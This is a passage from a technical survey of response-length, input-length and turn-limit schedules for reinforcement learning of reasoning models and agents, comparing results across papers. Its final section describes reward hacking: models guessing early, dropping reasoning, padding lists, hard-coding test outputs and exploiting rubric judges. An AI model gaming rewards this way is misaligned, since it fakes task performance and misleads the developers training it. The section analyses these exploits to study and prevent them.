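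In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shortened the responses of three reasoning models by training them with a limit of 4k tokens, then 3k, then 2k. They trained on 2,470 past AIME and AMC problems, scored truncated responses as wrong and stated the limit in the prompt. After each round, they tested the checkpoints on AIME 2022 and 2023. They ruled out any whose accuracy had fallen by more than a tenth relative to the original model, and continued from the remaining one with the shortest responses. The table gives average accuracy and response length on four mathematics tests, with an evaluation limit of 32k tokens.

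| Starting model | Before | 2k from the start | 4k, 3k, 2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The distilled model's responses became about two thirds shorter, and its average accuracy rose slightly. But its AIME 2024 score fell from 29.4% to 27.1%, so the gain came from the easier tests. The other two models' average accuracy fell by 2.5 and 3.2 points, and QwQ's AIME score fell from 78.8% to 72.5%. Hou and colleagues point out that the distilled model had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while the other two had already been through reinforcement learning. The distilled model therefore had more to gain from further training, which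 probably offset some of the accuracy it lost by giving shorter responses.

Lowering the limit gradually worked better than starting at 2k for the two small models, but not for QwQ. Three rounds probably also involved more training than one, which may explain part of the improvement.

The distilled model still averaged 5.6k tokens on AIME after training with a 2k limit. In the budget internalization study, by contrast, the average length of AIME responses mostly settled close to the training limit.

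Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, lowered a much smaller budget over 600 steps. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, was not a reasoning model. At step *t*, its budget was

$$B(t) = B_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/m \rfloor}$$

where *B*₀ is 256 tokens, γ is about 0.7 and *m* is 150 steps. The budget therefore fell from 256 to about 179, 125 and finally 87 tokens. It was a target rather than a cut-off. A separate reward rose with length up to the budget and fell back to zero at twice the budget, so the model also lost reward for writing too little.

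After training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, the model with the falling budget scored 86.2% on that test with 89 tokens per response. A model trained with a constant budget of 87 tokens scored 82.7% with 87 tokens per response. The falling budget also did better on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where the scores were 43.4% and 38.8%. However, the team trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so the MATH500 result does not show better performance on new problems.

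Hammoud and colleagues also varied how the budget fell from 256 to 87 tokens. Three equal drops gave an average accuracy of 60.0% on five tests, compared with 52.4% for a single drop halfway through. Both schedules had the same average budget, about 172 tokens, which suggests that the gradual descent helped. But nearly all of the difference came from MATH500, where the single-drop model scored only 9.8%. On GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the single-drop model did slightly better than the model with three drops.

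### A constant 4k limit with better optimization

Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the limit at 4k throughout. They argue that models lose accuracy under truncation because of poor optimization rather than the limit itself, and trace the loss to three causes.

The first is the noise that truncation adds to GRPO's advantages. To reduce it, they divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, its AIME accuracy kept falling. With the batch-wise version, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and was around three points higher at a similar response length.

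The second cause is entropy collapse. GRPO's clipping rule affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Raising the upper clipping bound keeps these words in the update. The third cause is that every rollout gets the same score on many prompts. The team discards and replaces these prompts.

The full recipe, DLER, gave these results at an evaluation limit of 32k:

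| Starting model | AIME 2024 | Average response on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.8% → 34.4% | 10,499 → 2,466 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.4% → 55.6% | 7,747 → 2,405 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 66.4% → 63.5% | 5,996 → 2,735 tokens |

Responses became 77% shorter for the smallest model and 69% shorter for the 7-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy on AIME. The strongest model, Nemotron, lost accuracy despite a looser training limit of 6k. Liu and colleagues blame the public training data, which they consider too easy for a model this strong. Alternatively, Nemotron may have relied more on long reasoning than the other models did.

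Merging the trained model with the original recovered the lost accuracy without further training. The merge scaled the largest quarter of the weight changes by 0.7 and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME, and its responses were still 46% shorter than the original's.

The team also tried several more elaborate length penalties with the same optimization settings. These gave different tradeoffs between accuracy and length, but none clearly beat truncation on both.

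Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, reached similar conclusions after about 200,000 GPU-hours of experiments. With a constant target of 4k tokens, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model quickly shortened its responses, then recovered accuracy at the new length. A developer therefore doesn't need a falling schedule to get this pattern.

They also compared two ways of enforcing the target. One cut off rollouts at 4k, and the other let them run to 16k but gave no reward to correct responses longer than 4k. Cutting rollouts off gave the better balance of accuracy and length, and it also saves compute. Wu and colleagues suggest that with the longer rollouts, failed responses are so much longer than successful ones that the model learns to treat shortness itself as the goal.

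### Compressing, extending and compressing again

Song and colleagues combine both directions in FastCuRL, which raises the limit twice and then lowers it. Using their split of DeepScaleR's problems by prompt length, they made one pass through the chosen set in each stage:

| Stage | Length limit | Training problems | Problems per step | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8k | Shorter prompts | 128 | 8 |
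| 2 | 16k | All | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 24k | Longer prompts | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 16k | All | 64 | 16 |

The last stage is meant to remove repetitive reasoning that returned when the model had a higher length limit. The finished model matched DeepScaleR's 43.1% on AIME 2024 after about 860 training steps, half as many as DeepScaleR used, and averaged 57.5% on five tests, compared with DeepScaleR's 56.9%. Training used 8 GPUs throughout.

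After three stages, the model averaged 55.0%. A fourth stage raised this to 57.5% with a 16k limit, 56.5% with 24k and 56.6% with 32k. Most of the gain at 16k therefore came from the extra training, and lowering the limit added about one point.

Other settings seem to have mattered more. A fifth stage at 16k lowered the average to 56.7% when Song and colleagues kept the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. When they removed both, the average rose to 61.6% and the AIME score to 49.6%. That model trained for about 2,620 steps in total, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

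They also trained the starting model at six constant length limits. Entropy fell quickly to a low value at 4k, 8k and 12k, but levelled off at 16k, 20k and 24k. They conclude that a model loses its ability to explore when the limit is too short. This conclusion raises doubts about their own schedule, which starts at 8k, though with a much larger entropy bonus than in these tests.

Entropy collapse can be avoided under a short limit. In the DLER runs at 4k, after the team raised the upper clipping bound, entropy dropped at first and then rose. A developer who sees entropy collapse in a short first stage can therefore try changing the optimization settings before abandoning the limit.

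### Cycling between 16k and 8k

*SIRI* repeats the cycle of compression and expansion. Its limit follows a cosine curve, so it changes a little at every step:

$$T(t) = \frac{T_{\max}+T_{\min}}{2} + \frac{T_{\max}-T_{\min}}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{C}\right)$$

The limit starts at *T*_max = 16,384 tokens, reaches *T*_min = 8,192 at step 320 and returns to *T*_max at step 640, which completes one cycle (*C* = 640 steps). The main runs lasted three cycles. The average limit was 12k tokens, about the same as DeepScaleR's.

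The team also trained models with a schedule that raised the limit from 8k to 16k, using the same data and clipping rule and a similar training time. They tested all models at a 16k limit with 64 samples per problem. They tested the alternating schedule twice, at the end of the third compression and at the end of the expansion that followed.

| Model | Schedule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
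| 1.5B | Before training | 28.2%, 12.3k tokens | 21.5%, 12.3k tokens |
| 1.5B | Rising | 42.8%, 10.5k | 30.9%, 10.4k |
| 1.5B | Alternating, compressed | 40.4%, 7.1k | 29.6%, 6.5k |
| 1.5B | Alternating, expanded | 43.6%, 10.0k | 32.2%, 9.7k |
| 7B | Before training | 53.5%, 10.3k | 38.3%, 11.1k |
| 7B | Rising | 57.6%, 10.0k | 40.8%, 10.7k |
| 7B | Alternating, compressed | 56.1%, 6.1k | 41.5%, 6.4k |
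| 7B | Alternating, expanded | 57.1%, 8.6k | 45.4%, 9.1k |

The compressed models are the strongest evidence for alternating. Their responses were 32 to 40% shorter than those of models trained on the rising schedule, and their accuracy was at most 2.4 points lower. The expanded models were slightly more accurate than the rising-schedule models in two of the four comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. Their only large lead was 4.6 points on AIME 2025, which is less than two problems.

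The compressed models have an advantage in this comparison because the rising schedule ended on its longest limit. A fairer baseline would add one short stage at the end, as FastCuRL does. Without that stage, the results don't show whether three cycles are better than a single compression after ordinary training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 33.3% to 38.1% and then 40.4% over successive compressions, as its responses shortened from 8.1k to 7.1k tokens, but it had also trained for longer each time.

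Accuracy dropped sharply during compression with cycles of 320 or 480 steps, but only mildly with cycles of 640 steps. Response length lagged behind the limit by 100 to 200 steps, so in a short cycle the limit may have changed direction before the model had adapted. A sudden switch to 8k hurt accuracy more than a smooth descent, but holding the limit at 16k for longer brought larger gains during expansion. These findings support lowering the limit slowly and, once it has risen again, keeping it high for a while.

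### A separate budget for each problem

A single limit can be longer than an easy problem needs but too short for a hard one. After their main run, Liu and colleagues tried a 2k-token limit for problems the model usually solved and a 4k-token limit for the rest. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens, but its AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%. The smaller model's responses became 15% shorter with no loss on AIME.

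In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tested more elaborate budgets on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each problem's budget started at the median length of the model's own correct responses, then shrank towards the earliest point at which the model would be correct if forced to answer. In a check before training, when all problems had the same limit, about half of them had no difference in score between rollouts. Budgets based on each problem's own response lengths reduced this to about 1%.

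That better signal did not lead to much shorter responses. The table shows results on AMC problems with a 16k cap:

| Training | Accuracy | Average reasoning length | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 6,280 tokens | none |
| Plain length penalty | 80.3% | 5,911 tokens | −5.9% |
| Best per-problem budget | 83.0% | 5,996 tokens | −4.5% |
| Per-problem budget, full training set | 79.2% | 6,264 tokens | −0.3% |

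The plain penalty shortened reasoning more than any per-problem budget did. The best budget's accuracy was 2.7 points higher, but Jayabahu and Adeleke estimate a sampling error of about four points. Even the plain penalty mainly removed the longest responses, and the median response became slightly longer.

Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that reinforcement learning on final answers can only trim the longest responses, because one score for thousands of tokens does not indicate where the model should stop. This is too general, since DLER reduced length by 69% from the same starting model. One possible reason for the difference is that DLER penalizes length more heavily. It truncates overlong responses, so even a correct one earns no reward. In one version of Jayabahu and Adeleke's reward, a correct answer always scored higher than a wrong one, however long it was.

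Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, propose a curriculum that sorts problems into four difficulty groups and adjusts each group's average budget as the model improves:

$$\mu_k = \mu_k(0)\,(1-0.6\,\rho_k) + 0.3\,(1-\rho_k)\,b_{\max}$$

Here *ρ*ₖ is the share of attempts in group *k* that succeed and *b*_max is 4,096 tokens. From a starting average of 1,500 tokens, the budget falls to 600 for a group the model always solves and rises to about 2,730 for one it never solves.

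The scheduler added only 0.6 to 0.9 points on MATH at a budget of 1,024 tokens, and most of the method's gain came from its other parts. The paper also contradicts itself in places, for example by describing a score of 61.5% as surpassing one of 62.4%. The paper is therefore weak evidence that a curriculum over budgets is worth the effort.

### Rising, falling and alternating schedules compared

Several of these recipes started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so they can be roughly compared. The last column is the AIME 2024 score divided by the average response length in thousands of tokens.

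| Recipe | Length limits | Evaluation limit | AIME 2024 | Average response | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 32k | 29.4% | 15.5k | 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 8k, 16k, 24k | 32k | 40.3% | 9.5k | 4.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8k, 16k, 24k | 16k | 41.1% | 8.6k | 4.8 |
| SIRI, expanded | 16k to 8k and back | 16k | 43.6% | 10.0k | 4.3 |
| SIRI, compressed | 16k to 8k and back | 16k | 40.4% | 7.1k | 5.7 |
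| ThinkPrune | 4k, 3k, 2k | 32k | 27.1% | 5.6k | 4.8 |
| DeepScaleR, then ThinkPrune | 8k, 16k, 24k, 4k, 3k, 2k | 32k | 36.5% | 5.3k | 6.9 |
| DLER | 4k | 32k | 34.4% | 3.6k | 9.7 |

The rising and alternating schedules reached the highest accuracy, and the recipes that ended at 4k or less gave the shortest responses. DLER, which used no schedule, had by far the highest accuracy per token. However, a recipe can raise this ratio by shortening responses even if it loses accuracy. A developer who needs at least 40% on AIME would still have to choose DeepScaleR or SIRI.

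The two ThinkPrune rows suggest that it helps to improve the model before shortening its responses. Starting from DeepScaleR gave a score 9.4 points higher than starting from the distilled model, with slightly shorter responses. But DeepScaleR's stages also added about 1,750 steps of training on a much larger set of problems.

DLER and ThinkPrune differ in too many ways for DLER's lead to show that a constant limit is better than a falling one. DLER trained on about 40,000 problems, compared with ThinkPrune's 2,470, and it changed the algorithm. ThinkPrune's rule for choosing checkpoints was also designed to allow some loss of accuracy. A fair test would run DLER's settings with both a constant and a falling limit.

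The evaluation limits differ too. Based on the two DeepScaleR rows, which come from separate teams, this difference seems to change a trained model's accuracy by about a point and its average length by about a tenth. Training time can matter much more. JustRL started from the same model and reached 52.6% after 4,380 steps with a constant 16k limit, well above every recipe in the table.

Tests at a very short evaluation limit would be even less informative, because they mostly measure whether the model finishes. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a 4k limit and rewarded it only for short responses, not correct ones. Its AIME 2024 accuracy at 4k rose from 1.3% to 42.9% as the truncation rate fell from 98% to 47%. The best checkpoint averaged 63.1% on six tests, slightly above the 62.6% from ordinary GRPO with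 a reward for correct answers. Performance collapsed with further training.

Results from small distilled models may also overstate how safe compression is for stronger ones. QwQ-32B and the Nemotron model both lost accuracy when their responses shrank by about half. Wu and colleagues had better results with milder compression. They shortened the responses of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model by 14%, from 17.3k to 14.8k tokens, and its average AIME 2025 score rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. Across the seven Qwen3 models they trained, average accuracy held steady or improved. But in three of them, the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by one or two, so these models may have become more consistent on familiar problems while losing some ability to solve the hardest ones.

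## Lengthening the input or the number of agent steps

Developers use similar schedules for how much text a model must read and for how many actions an agent may take. An agent is a model that works on a task by acting, for example by searching the web, clicking a link or calling a program. Each action and the reply to it make up a turn. These schedules also start low and rise, but a task that exceeds the limit meets a different fate in each case:

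| Limit | What it restricts | What happens to a task that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Tokens the model writes | The response stops early and usually counts as wrong |
| Input length | Tokens the model reads | The task waits for a later stage, or the model gets a shorter version |
| Turns | Actions the agent takes | The attempt stops early and counts as a failure |

Raising the input limit gives the model harder tasks, because the relevant facts are spread through more text. A short input limit does not cut off the model's answers, so it does not push the model to reason more briefly. A turn limit does cut attempts off, and an agent often cannot adapt by working more concisely, because even if it can shorten its reasoning, it still has to open the pages whose contents it needs.

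The limits also interact, because each tool's reply becomes part of what the agent reads on its next turn.

### Two phases of document length in QwenLong-L1

In *QwenLong-L1* (2025), Wan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to answer questions about long documents such as financial reports. They first compared reinforcement learning on short and long inputs. With long inputs, the reward rose more slowly, entropy fell further, and the model's divergence from its reference copy occasionally jumped.

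They therefore split training into phases by input length. If |*x*| is the length of the question and |*c*| the length of the document, phase *k* uses only examples for which

$$L_{k-1} < |x| + |c| \le L_k, \qquad L_0 = 0$$

*L*₁ was 20k tokens and *L*₂ was 60k, so a question about a 40k-token document appeared only in the second phase. The response limit was 10k tokens in both phases.

The rule also removes short examples from the second phase, so the team brought some of the hardest ones back. They defined an example's difficulty as 1 divided by the average reward of the original model's responses, so an example solved in one of eight attempts has a difficulty of 8. In practice, they kept examples with an average accuracy of zero. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from such an example until at least one rollout succeeds, so resampling it helps only if the model has improved in the meantime.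 In the second phase, the model still earned much lower rewards on these examples than on the rest, and they kept entropy higher.

Before reinforcement learning, a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning used about 5,300 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, with inputs of up to 20k tokens. Average accuracy on seven tests of document question answering was:

| Model | Before training | After the warm-up | After GRPO | After DAPO |
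|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 64.2% | 65.0% | 68.2% | 68.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 65.6% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 70.7% |

Wan and colleagues compared the two phases with a single phase on all input lengths, using GRPO and DAPO, each with and without the warm-up. Two phases did better in all four cases, and resampling hard examples improved results further. Entropy collapsed in the single phase. The warm-up improved results in every setting, but the phases helped less after it, which suggests that both partly solve the same problem of a model unused to long documents.

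After a longer warm-up on 10,000 examples that included long documents, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 67.1%. Reinforcement learning raised this to only 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for the model that had the short warm-up. Wan and colleagues conclude that too much supervised training can leave a model stuck. However, the model with the longer warm-up had one phase of reinforcement learning instead of several, which could also explain the gap. The 0.8-point difference is also weak evidence because six of the seven tests have only 200 questions each.

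### Longer inputs through irrelevant text

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), the successor to QwenLong-L1, also trained a model on progressively longer inputs. Its training examples averaged 34k tokens, three times the average for QwenLong-L1, and the longest had about 120k. The developers reached these lengths partly by inserting irrelevant documents around the relevant ones, which makes the evidence harder to find without changing the question or the correct answer. They discarded any question that the model could no longer answer at all afterward.

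The finished model scored 9.9 points higher on average than its starting point, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on tests of reasoning over long inputs. The rising input length was only one of several changes behind this gain. The developers also used nearly nine times as many training examples as for QwenLong-L1, balanced the task types in each batch, and changed the algorithm to control updates from failed responses based on the model's entropy.

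NVIDIA used irrelevant text in a similar way when it trained its *Nemotron-Cascade* models to repair software. The model reads a bug report and several files, then writes a patch. To build a prompt, NVIDIA started with the files that needed changes and added irrelevant ones until the next would exceed the input limit. Raising the limit therefore adds more irrelevant files to the prompt for the same bug, and it also admits bugs whose own files were previously too long.

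The input limit was 16k tokens until the reward levelled off, and then 24k. The response limit stayed at 16k. NVIDIA reports that starting at 24k led to worse final performance, but gives no figures. It says this is because the model at first struggles to combine information across a long input. The sequence lengths used in earlier supervised training support this explanation. They were at most 32k tokens, exactly enough for 16k of input and 16k of response. With a 24k input limit, the total could reach 40k, so a model that started there would have had to learn the task and get used to unfamiliar lengths at the same time.

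NVIDIA also trained an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model with four input limits. The table shows the share of bugs it repaired on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software issues, averaged over four attempts.

| Input limit in training | Given only the files that need changes | Given four files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| 16k | 44.0% | 41.6% |
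| 24k | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| 32k | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| 40k | 42.8% | 41.5% |

Raising the limit on training inputs, up to 32k, helped slightly when the test prompt contained irrelevant files. But the four trained models differ by at most 1.3 points in either column, so the limit mattered less than the training itself. NVIDIA used 24k for its 8-billion-parameter models and 32k for the larger one.

For mathematics, NVIDIA raised the response limit instead, from 24k to 32k and then 40k. When its 8-billion-parameter models started at 24k, the limit typically cut off 30 to 50% of responses. NVIDIA masked these because it expected accuracy to fall sharply if they were scored as wrong. In software repair, it also masked responses that reached the 16k limit, but raising the input limit there did not change the response limit.

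Keeping the response limit low while inputs grow may still have a drawback. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to quote the relevant passages of a document, summarize them and then answer. They raised the input limit from 32k to 64k and then 128k tokens, with one pass through the data per stage, while responses could not exceed about 2k. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average on seven tests from 29.2 to 32.6. The team did not compare this schedule with starting at 128k.

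The trained model gained only one point when the test allowed 16k tokens per response instead of 4k. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model that Xia and colleagues did not train, rose from 22.4 to 43.7. The trained model's small gain resembles budget internalization, but the evidence is indirect. The model's fixed format encourages brevity, and it was not built from a reasoning model, so it may never have benefited from long responses.

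### When a turn limit makes a task impossible

Let *m*(*u*) be the smallest number of turns in which anyone could complete task *u*. With a limit of *K* turns, the success rate can never exceed the share of tasks that fit:

$$\text{success rate} \le \Pr\big(m(u) \le K\big)$$

If 30% of the tasks need more than ten turns, an agent limited to ten can solve at most 70%. It also learns nothing from the other 30%. On the tasks it can solve, the limit penalizes exploring before finding the right approach.

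A high limit causes a different problem early in training. A weak agent that has stopped making progress keeps acting until it runs out of turns, and each useless action takes time and adds text to its context. A single score then applies to dozens of actions, so the update treats the mistake that ruined the attempt the same as the sensible steps before it.

### ScalingInter-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, propose a rising schedule called ScalingInter-RL. After every Δ training steps, the turn limit *h* increases by an increment δ:

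$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \delta_h$$

The team tested the idea on questions that the agent answers with a search engine. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed. With a fixed limit of five, it was stable but levelled off early. With the rising schedule, the reward grew slowly at first but ended higher than with either fixed limit.

They also compared the schedule with ordinary reinforcement learning in five environments, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last column gives the difference in scores as a number of tasks.

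| Environment | Ordinary training | ScalingInter-RL | Additional tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 22.0% | 26.0% | 2 of 50 |
| Deep Search (answering questions by searching) | 34.0% | 38.3% | 17 of 400 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 89.0% | 91.0% | 2 of 100 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 92.2% | 96.7% | 4 of 90 |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% | 13 of 200 |

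The gains are modest, and any one of them could be due to chance, but all five favour the schedule. Xi and colleagues in one place give 16% for ordinary training on WebArena, which would make the gain there look much larger, but their results for each type of website combine to give 22% overall.

### An independent test of rising turn limits

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested ScalingInter-RL against fixed limits on two other sets of tasks in *Elastic Horizon*. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for shopping, music and email, and BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly over several turns. They also tested their own method, Elastic Horizon, and TTI, a schedule from research on web agents that raises the limit in larger jumps. The table gives average success over eight attempts after 200 training steps.

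| Turn limit | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 throughout | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| 50 throughout | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| ScalingInter-RL, 10 rising to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| TTI, 15, 20, 30, then 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

ScalingInter-RL beat both fixed limits in all four columns, which supports the original claim. TTI beat the fixed limit of 50 in only two, so raising the limit during training does not by itself ensure better results. The better fixed limit depended on the task. On AppWorld, 15 turns were too few, whereas on BFCL the limit of 50 did worse and made the smaller model's training unstable.

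Elastic Horizon sets the limit from the agent's own successes. It takes the 90th percentile of the number of turns in recent successful attempts, *P*₉₀, adds ten, and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards the result:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10)$$

The limit rises when the longer successful runs end within ten turns of it and falls otherwise. In the middle of training on AppWorld, the 14-billion-parameter model used 25% fewer tokens per step with this method than with ordinary GRPO.

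A well-chosen fixed limit might work as well as a schedule. Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on AppWorld with fixed limits between 10 and 80 turns. Its best-of-eight score rose from about 17% at 10 turns to about 60% at 30, and stayed level up to 60 turns. In the main comparison, Elastic Horizon had the highest best-of-eight score, 56.9%, while a fixed limit of 50 reached only 49.2%. Because a limit of 50 scored about 60% in the other set of runs, the two sets may have measured success differently. Even so, the main comparison did not include a fixed limit of 30, which would have been the natural alternative to test against a schedule.

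### From 25 to 75 turns in Long-MDR

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a rising limit to a much longer task. Its 9-billion-parameter agent researches questions about images by searching, reading web pages and examining pictures. The schedule, called Progressive Horizon Expansion, raised the limit from 25 turns to 75 while keeping the context window at 128k tokens. Any attempt with more than one tool call in a turn earned no reward, so the agent could not get around the limit by combining calls.

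Other parts of the recipe changed along with the limit:

| Training steps | Turn limit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25 | A larger model guides the agent's choice of words |
| 6–15 | 50 | Guidance ends |
| 16–20 | 75 | None |
| 21–25 | 75 | Restart from step 20 with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and a lower learning rate |

The first attempt at these steps stopped improving after entropy collapsed, and the restart followed. Validation accuracy rose over the run, but the last part of the rise came after the restart, when the turn limit did not change.

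For comparison, Tai and colleagues trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the start. Its early accuracy was about the same as with 25 turns, and it then declined. They take this as a reason to begin with a lower limit. However, the larger model guided this agent throughout training, and an agent with continued guidance and only 25 turns also declined, so prolonged guidance is a likely cause of both declines. The comparison does suggest that the extra turns brought little benefit at first.

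The agent rarely needed the full allowance. It averaged 14.3 tool calls per attempt in the first five steps and 21.7 in the last five, still below the original limit of 25. Failed attempts used more calls than successful ones at every step, so part of the increased allowance went to unsuccessful searches.

Generating a batch of attempts took 14.8 minutes on average in the first stage, which lasted five steps, and 25.3 minutes afterwards. If those five steps had taken as long as the later ones, generation over the whole run would have taken only about 9% longer. A first stage this short saves little compute, so the case for it depends mainly on whether it helps the agent learn better.

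The finished agent led others of similar size on five of six tests. On BrowseComp-V³, a test of research that combines images and text, it scored 35.7% with 50 turns, while a validation run with 75 turns reached 42.3%. The extra turns may explain much of the difference, but the formal test also blocked web pages that might contain the answers, and the validation run may not have.

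## Ways of gaining reward without reasoning better

Reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task better. A length limit creates few of the flaws that models exploit, but it affects how much reward each exploit yields.

| Why the exploit pays | What the model does | Effect of a tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
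| Unfinished work earns nothing, or brevity earns a bonus | Guesses early, skips checks or drops the reasoning | The exploit pays more |
| The grader favours more text | Pads, repeats itself or lists many answers | The exploit has less room |
| The checker accepts something other than a solution | Hard-codes test outputs or copies a leaked answer | Depends on whether the exploit is shorter than honest work |
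| The rules for enforcing the limit leave a gap | Lets doubtful attempts run past a limit that carries no penalty | The exploit may become more common |

Skywork's experiment with masking is the clearest example of the last row.

### Guessing early and dropping the reasoning

Under the usual rule, a truncated response and a wrong answer both earn zero, so a guess costs nothing. Suppose a model that is running out of room would be right with probability *g* if it answered now. If it continues, it finishes in time with probability *f* and is then right with probability *a*. Answering now earns more on average when

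$$g > f \times a$$

On a question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If the model has a 30% chance of finishing within the length limit and would then be right 80% of the time, continuing gives a correct answer only 24% of the time, so guessing is better. On AIME, a blind guess is right about one time in a thousand, so guessing helps only if the model already has a good idea of the answer.

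*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of rushing in a model for programming contests. As a response neared the end of the context window, the model shortened its reasoning and hurried to submit something, once writing "Given the time". Sometimes it tried to translate a solution it seemed to remember from another programming language. The paper does not report how often this happened. On hard problems, 24 of 43 responses between 10k and 20k tokens passed, compared with 13 of 68 between 20k and 32k. Rushing may explain part of that drop, but the hardest problems probably also drew the longest responses.

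Reasoning can also disappear when no tight limit seems to apply. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for matching the correct label. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, followed by just "True" or "False". The researchers then changed how they normalized the updates to reduce a length bias, so GRPO's division by response length may have contributed.

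*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a Qwen3 model learned to pick the better of two research ideas. Late in a run of about 24,000 steps, its responses suddenly lengthened and its reward fell. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to give an answer in the required format, and the reward recovered to its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking because the model bypassed the intended reasoning. But the model earned as much reward without the reasoning, so the reasoning may not have been helping much.

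*Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ShorterBetter, a method that rewards brevity. Accuracy stabilized over the first 200 steps, then declined as responses kept shrinking. After more than 600 steps, the model was leaving its reasoning section empty.

*HMPO* (2026) tries to prevent short wrong answers by multiplying a reward for accuracy by a reward for brevity. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however short it is. But a correct answer that exceeds the budget also earns nothing, so when full reasoning would run over the budget, guessing doesn't lower the model's reward.

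Skipped checks are harder to measure than missing explanations, because accuracy alone does not show which steps a model left out.

### Padding, repetition and many answers

Some graders give more reward for more text. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions it recognizes in its input. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so extra words carried little penalty and each one added a chance of matching the reference answer. The model learned to produce long lists. If each word independently had a 20% chance of matching, a list of five would contain at least one match 67% of the time. The developers then reduced the reward according to the number of words.

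This trick does not work with an ordinary mathematics checker, which reads only one final answer. A model can still try several approaches in its chain of thought and choose among them, but that is legitimate reasoning and one of the main reasons to allow more tokens.

Rubrics also tend to favour longer responses. A rubric is a list of criteria that a second model, the judge, uses to score a response. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, rewarded a model for each criterion its reasoning met. They point out that a model can meet more criteria by writing more, including redundant, circular or invented reasoning. They therefore added a term to the reward that falls steadily with length:

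$$R_{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{|o|}{L}$$

where |*o*| is the length of the reasoning and *L* is a reference length. With both terms in the reward, the length of the reasoning settled at a stable level.

Longer responses under a rubric are not necessarily padded. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that responses became much longer during reinforcement learning with rubric rewards. The researchers suspected reward hacking and repeated the training with a length penalty that began at 8k tokens and removed the whole reward at 16k.

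| Training | Score on CL-bench | Average reasoning | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | Not given | Not given |
| Rubric reward | 24.6% | 10,481 tokens | 2,569 tokens |
| Rubric reward with length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 tokens | 1,754 tokens |

The penalty more than cancelled the gain from reinforcement learning, so at least some of the additional text was probably useful. The penalized model's reasoning settled at about half the length at which the penalty began. A developer who sees responses lengthen should check whether accuracy depends on the added text before penalizing it.

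### MiniMax-M1's length-biased reward model

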